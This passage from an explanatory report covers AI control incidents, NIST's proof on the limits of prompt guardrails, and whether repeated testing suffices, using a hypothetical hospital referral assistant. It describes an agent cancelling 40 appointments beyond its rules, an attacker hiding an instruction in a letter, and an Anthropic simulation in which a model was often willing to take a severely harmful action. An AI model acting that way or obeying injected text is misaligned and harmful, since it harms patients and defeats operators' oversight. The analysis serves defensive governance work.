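The advice introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. If the referral assistant broke the hospital's rules by cancelling 40 appointments to make room for one urgent patient, that would be a control incident. If it cancelled them because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a letter, the hospital would still have a security incident but not a control incident, because the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction. The hospital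 therefore needs to know why the agent acted before it can classify the event, which is a good reason to keep detailed logs.

NIST is also working on incidents more generally. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating its guidelines on security incidents, helping model developers prepare, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities would help the hospital most, since nobody has yet told it whom to contact when the assistant starts malfunctioning after an update.

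### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST presented a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, as support for continuous monitoring and updating. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers an organisation that blocks some prompts (the text users enter) and allows the rest. A "checker" confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

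The argument resembles an old puzzle. "The smallest number that nobody can describe in under fifteen words" is itself a description in under fifteen words. Vassilev uses computer programs instead of descriptions:

1. There are infinitely many prompts to block, because adding harmless words to one produces another.
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So some blocked prompts can be printed only by a program longer than n.
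3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print the prompt.
4. This search program is short. The only part that grows is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million. So for large n, a program shorter than n would print a prompt that no program that short can print. The checker therefore can't verify the fact, even though it is true.

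The theorem shows that for any checker, there are truths about blocked prompts that it can't verify. NIST draws a stronger conclusion, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the unverifiable truths in the proof concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. For example, the theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, yet that filter is perfectly robust. NIST's conclusion presumably requires the further assumption that the system must answer a wide range of harmless prompts.

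Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. A complete list of prompts to block could then exist in principle, but nobody could write it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces.

The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, or how hard finding one would be. It covers only attacks through prompts, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that does harm without an attacker. It also doesn't prove that continuous updating works. The reason to update is practical: each new rule may stop some known attacks, and finding new ones may eventually take more resources than attackers have. NIST recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating regularly, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

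### Repeating old checks or writing new ones

There is a good case that the existing frameworks are enough if organisations repeat the steps often. The AI Act already requires risk management throughout the lifecycle, and the three US agencies tie their practices to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Vassilev also assigns guardrails to the four functions of NIST's AI framework, and isolating a test network is not new.

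Repetition also handles changing models fairly well. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Anthropic found that the model from the most serious case was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A result for one version is a poor guide to the next, so each version needs its own test.

But repeating a test doesn't reveal problems that the test doesn't cover. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, so running its old tests every week wouldn't have caught the problem. Repetition also doesn't settle who has to test after a supplier's update, and it exposes outsiders to more tests.

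Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and that new public, standardised testing tools are therefore needed. Taylor set up NIST's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company.

The lifecycle seems to need additions to fill these gaps, rather than replacement. Organisations could assess the risk of a test before they run it, and could validate a system again whenever its model, tools or permissions change. Repeated validation would take a lot of staff time. If a nurse needs three minutes to check each of the 500 referral letters, one round takes 25 hours, and monthly updates would take 300 hours a year. A thousand hospitals would spend 300,000 hours, much of it repeating the same checks on the same model. A shared public test could replace those repeated checks, but each hospital would still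 have to test the assistant with its own permissions and booking system.
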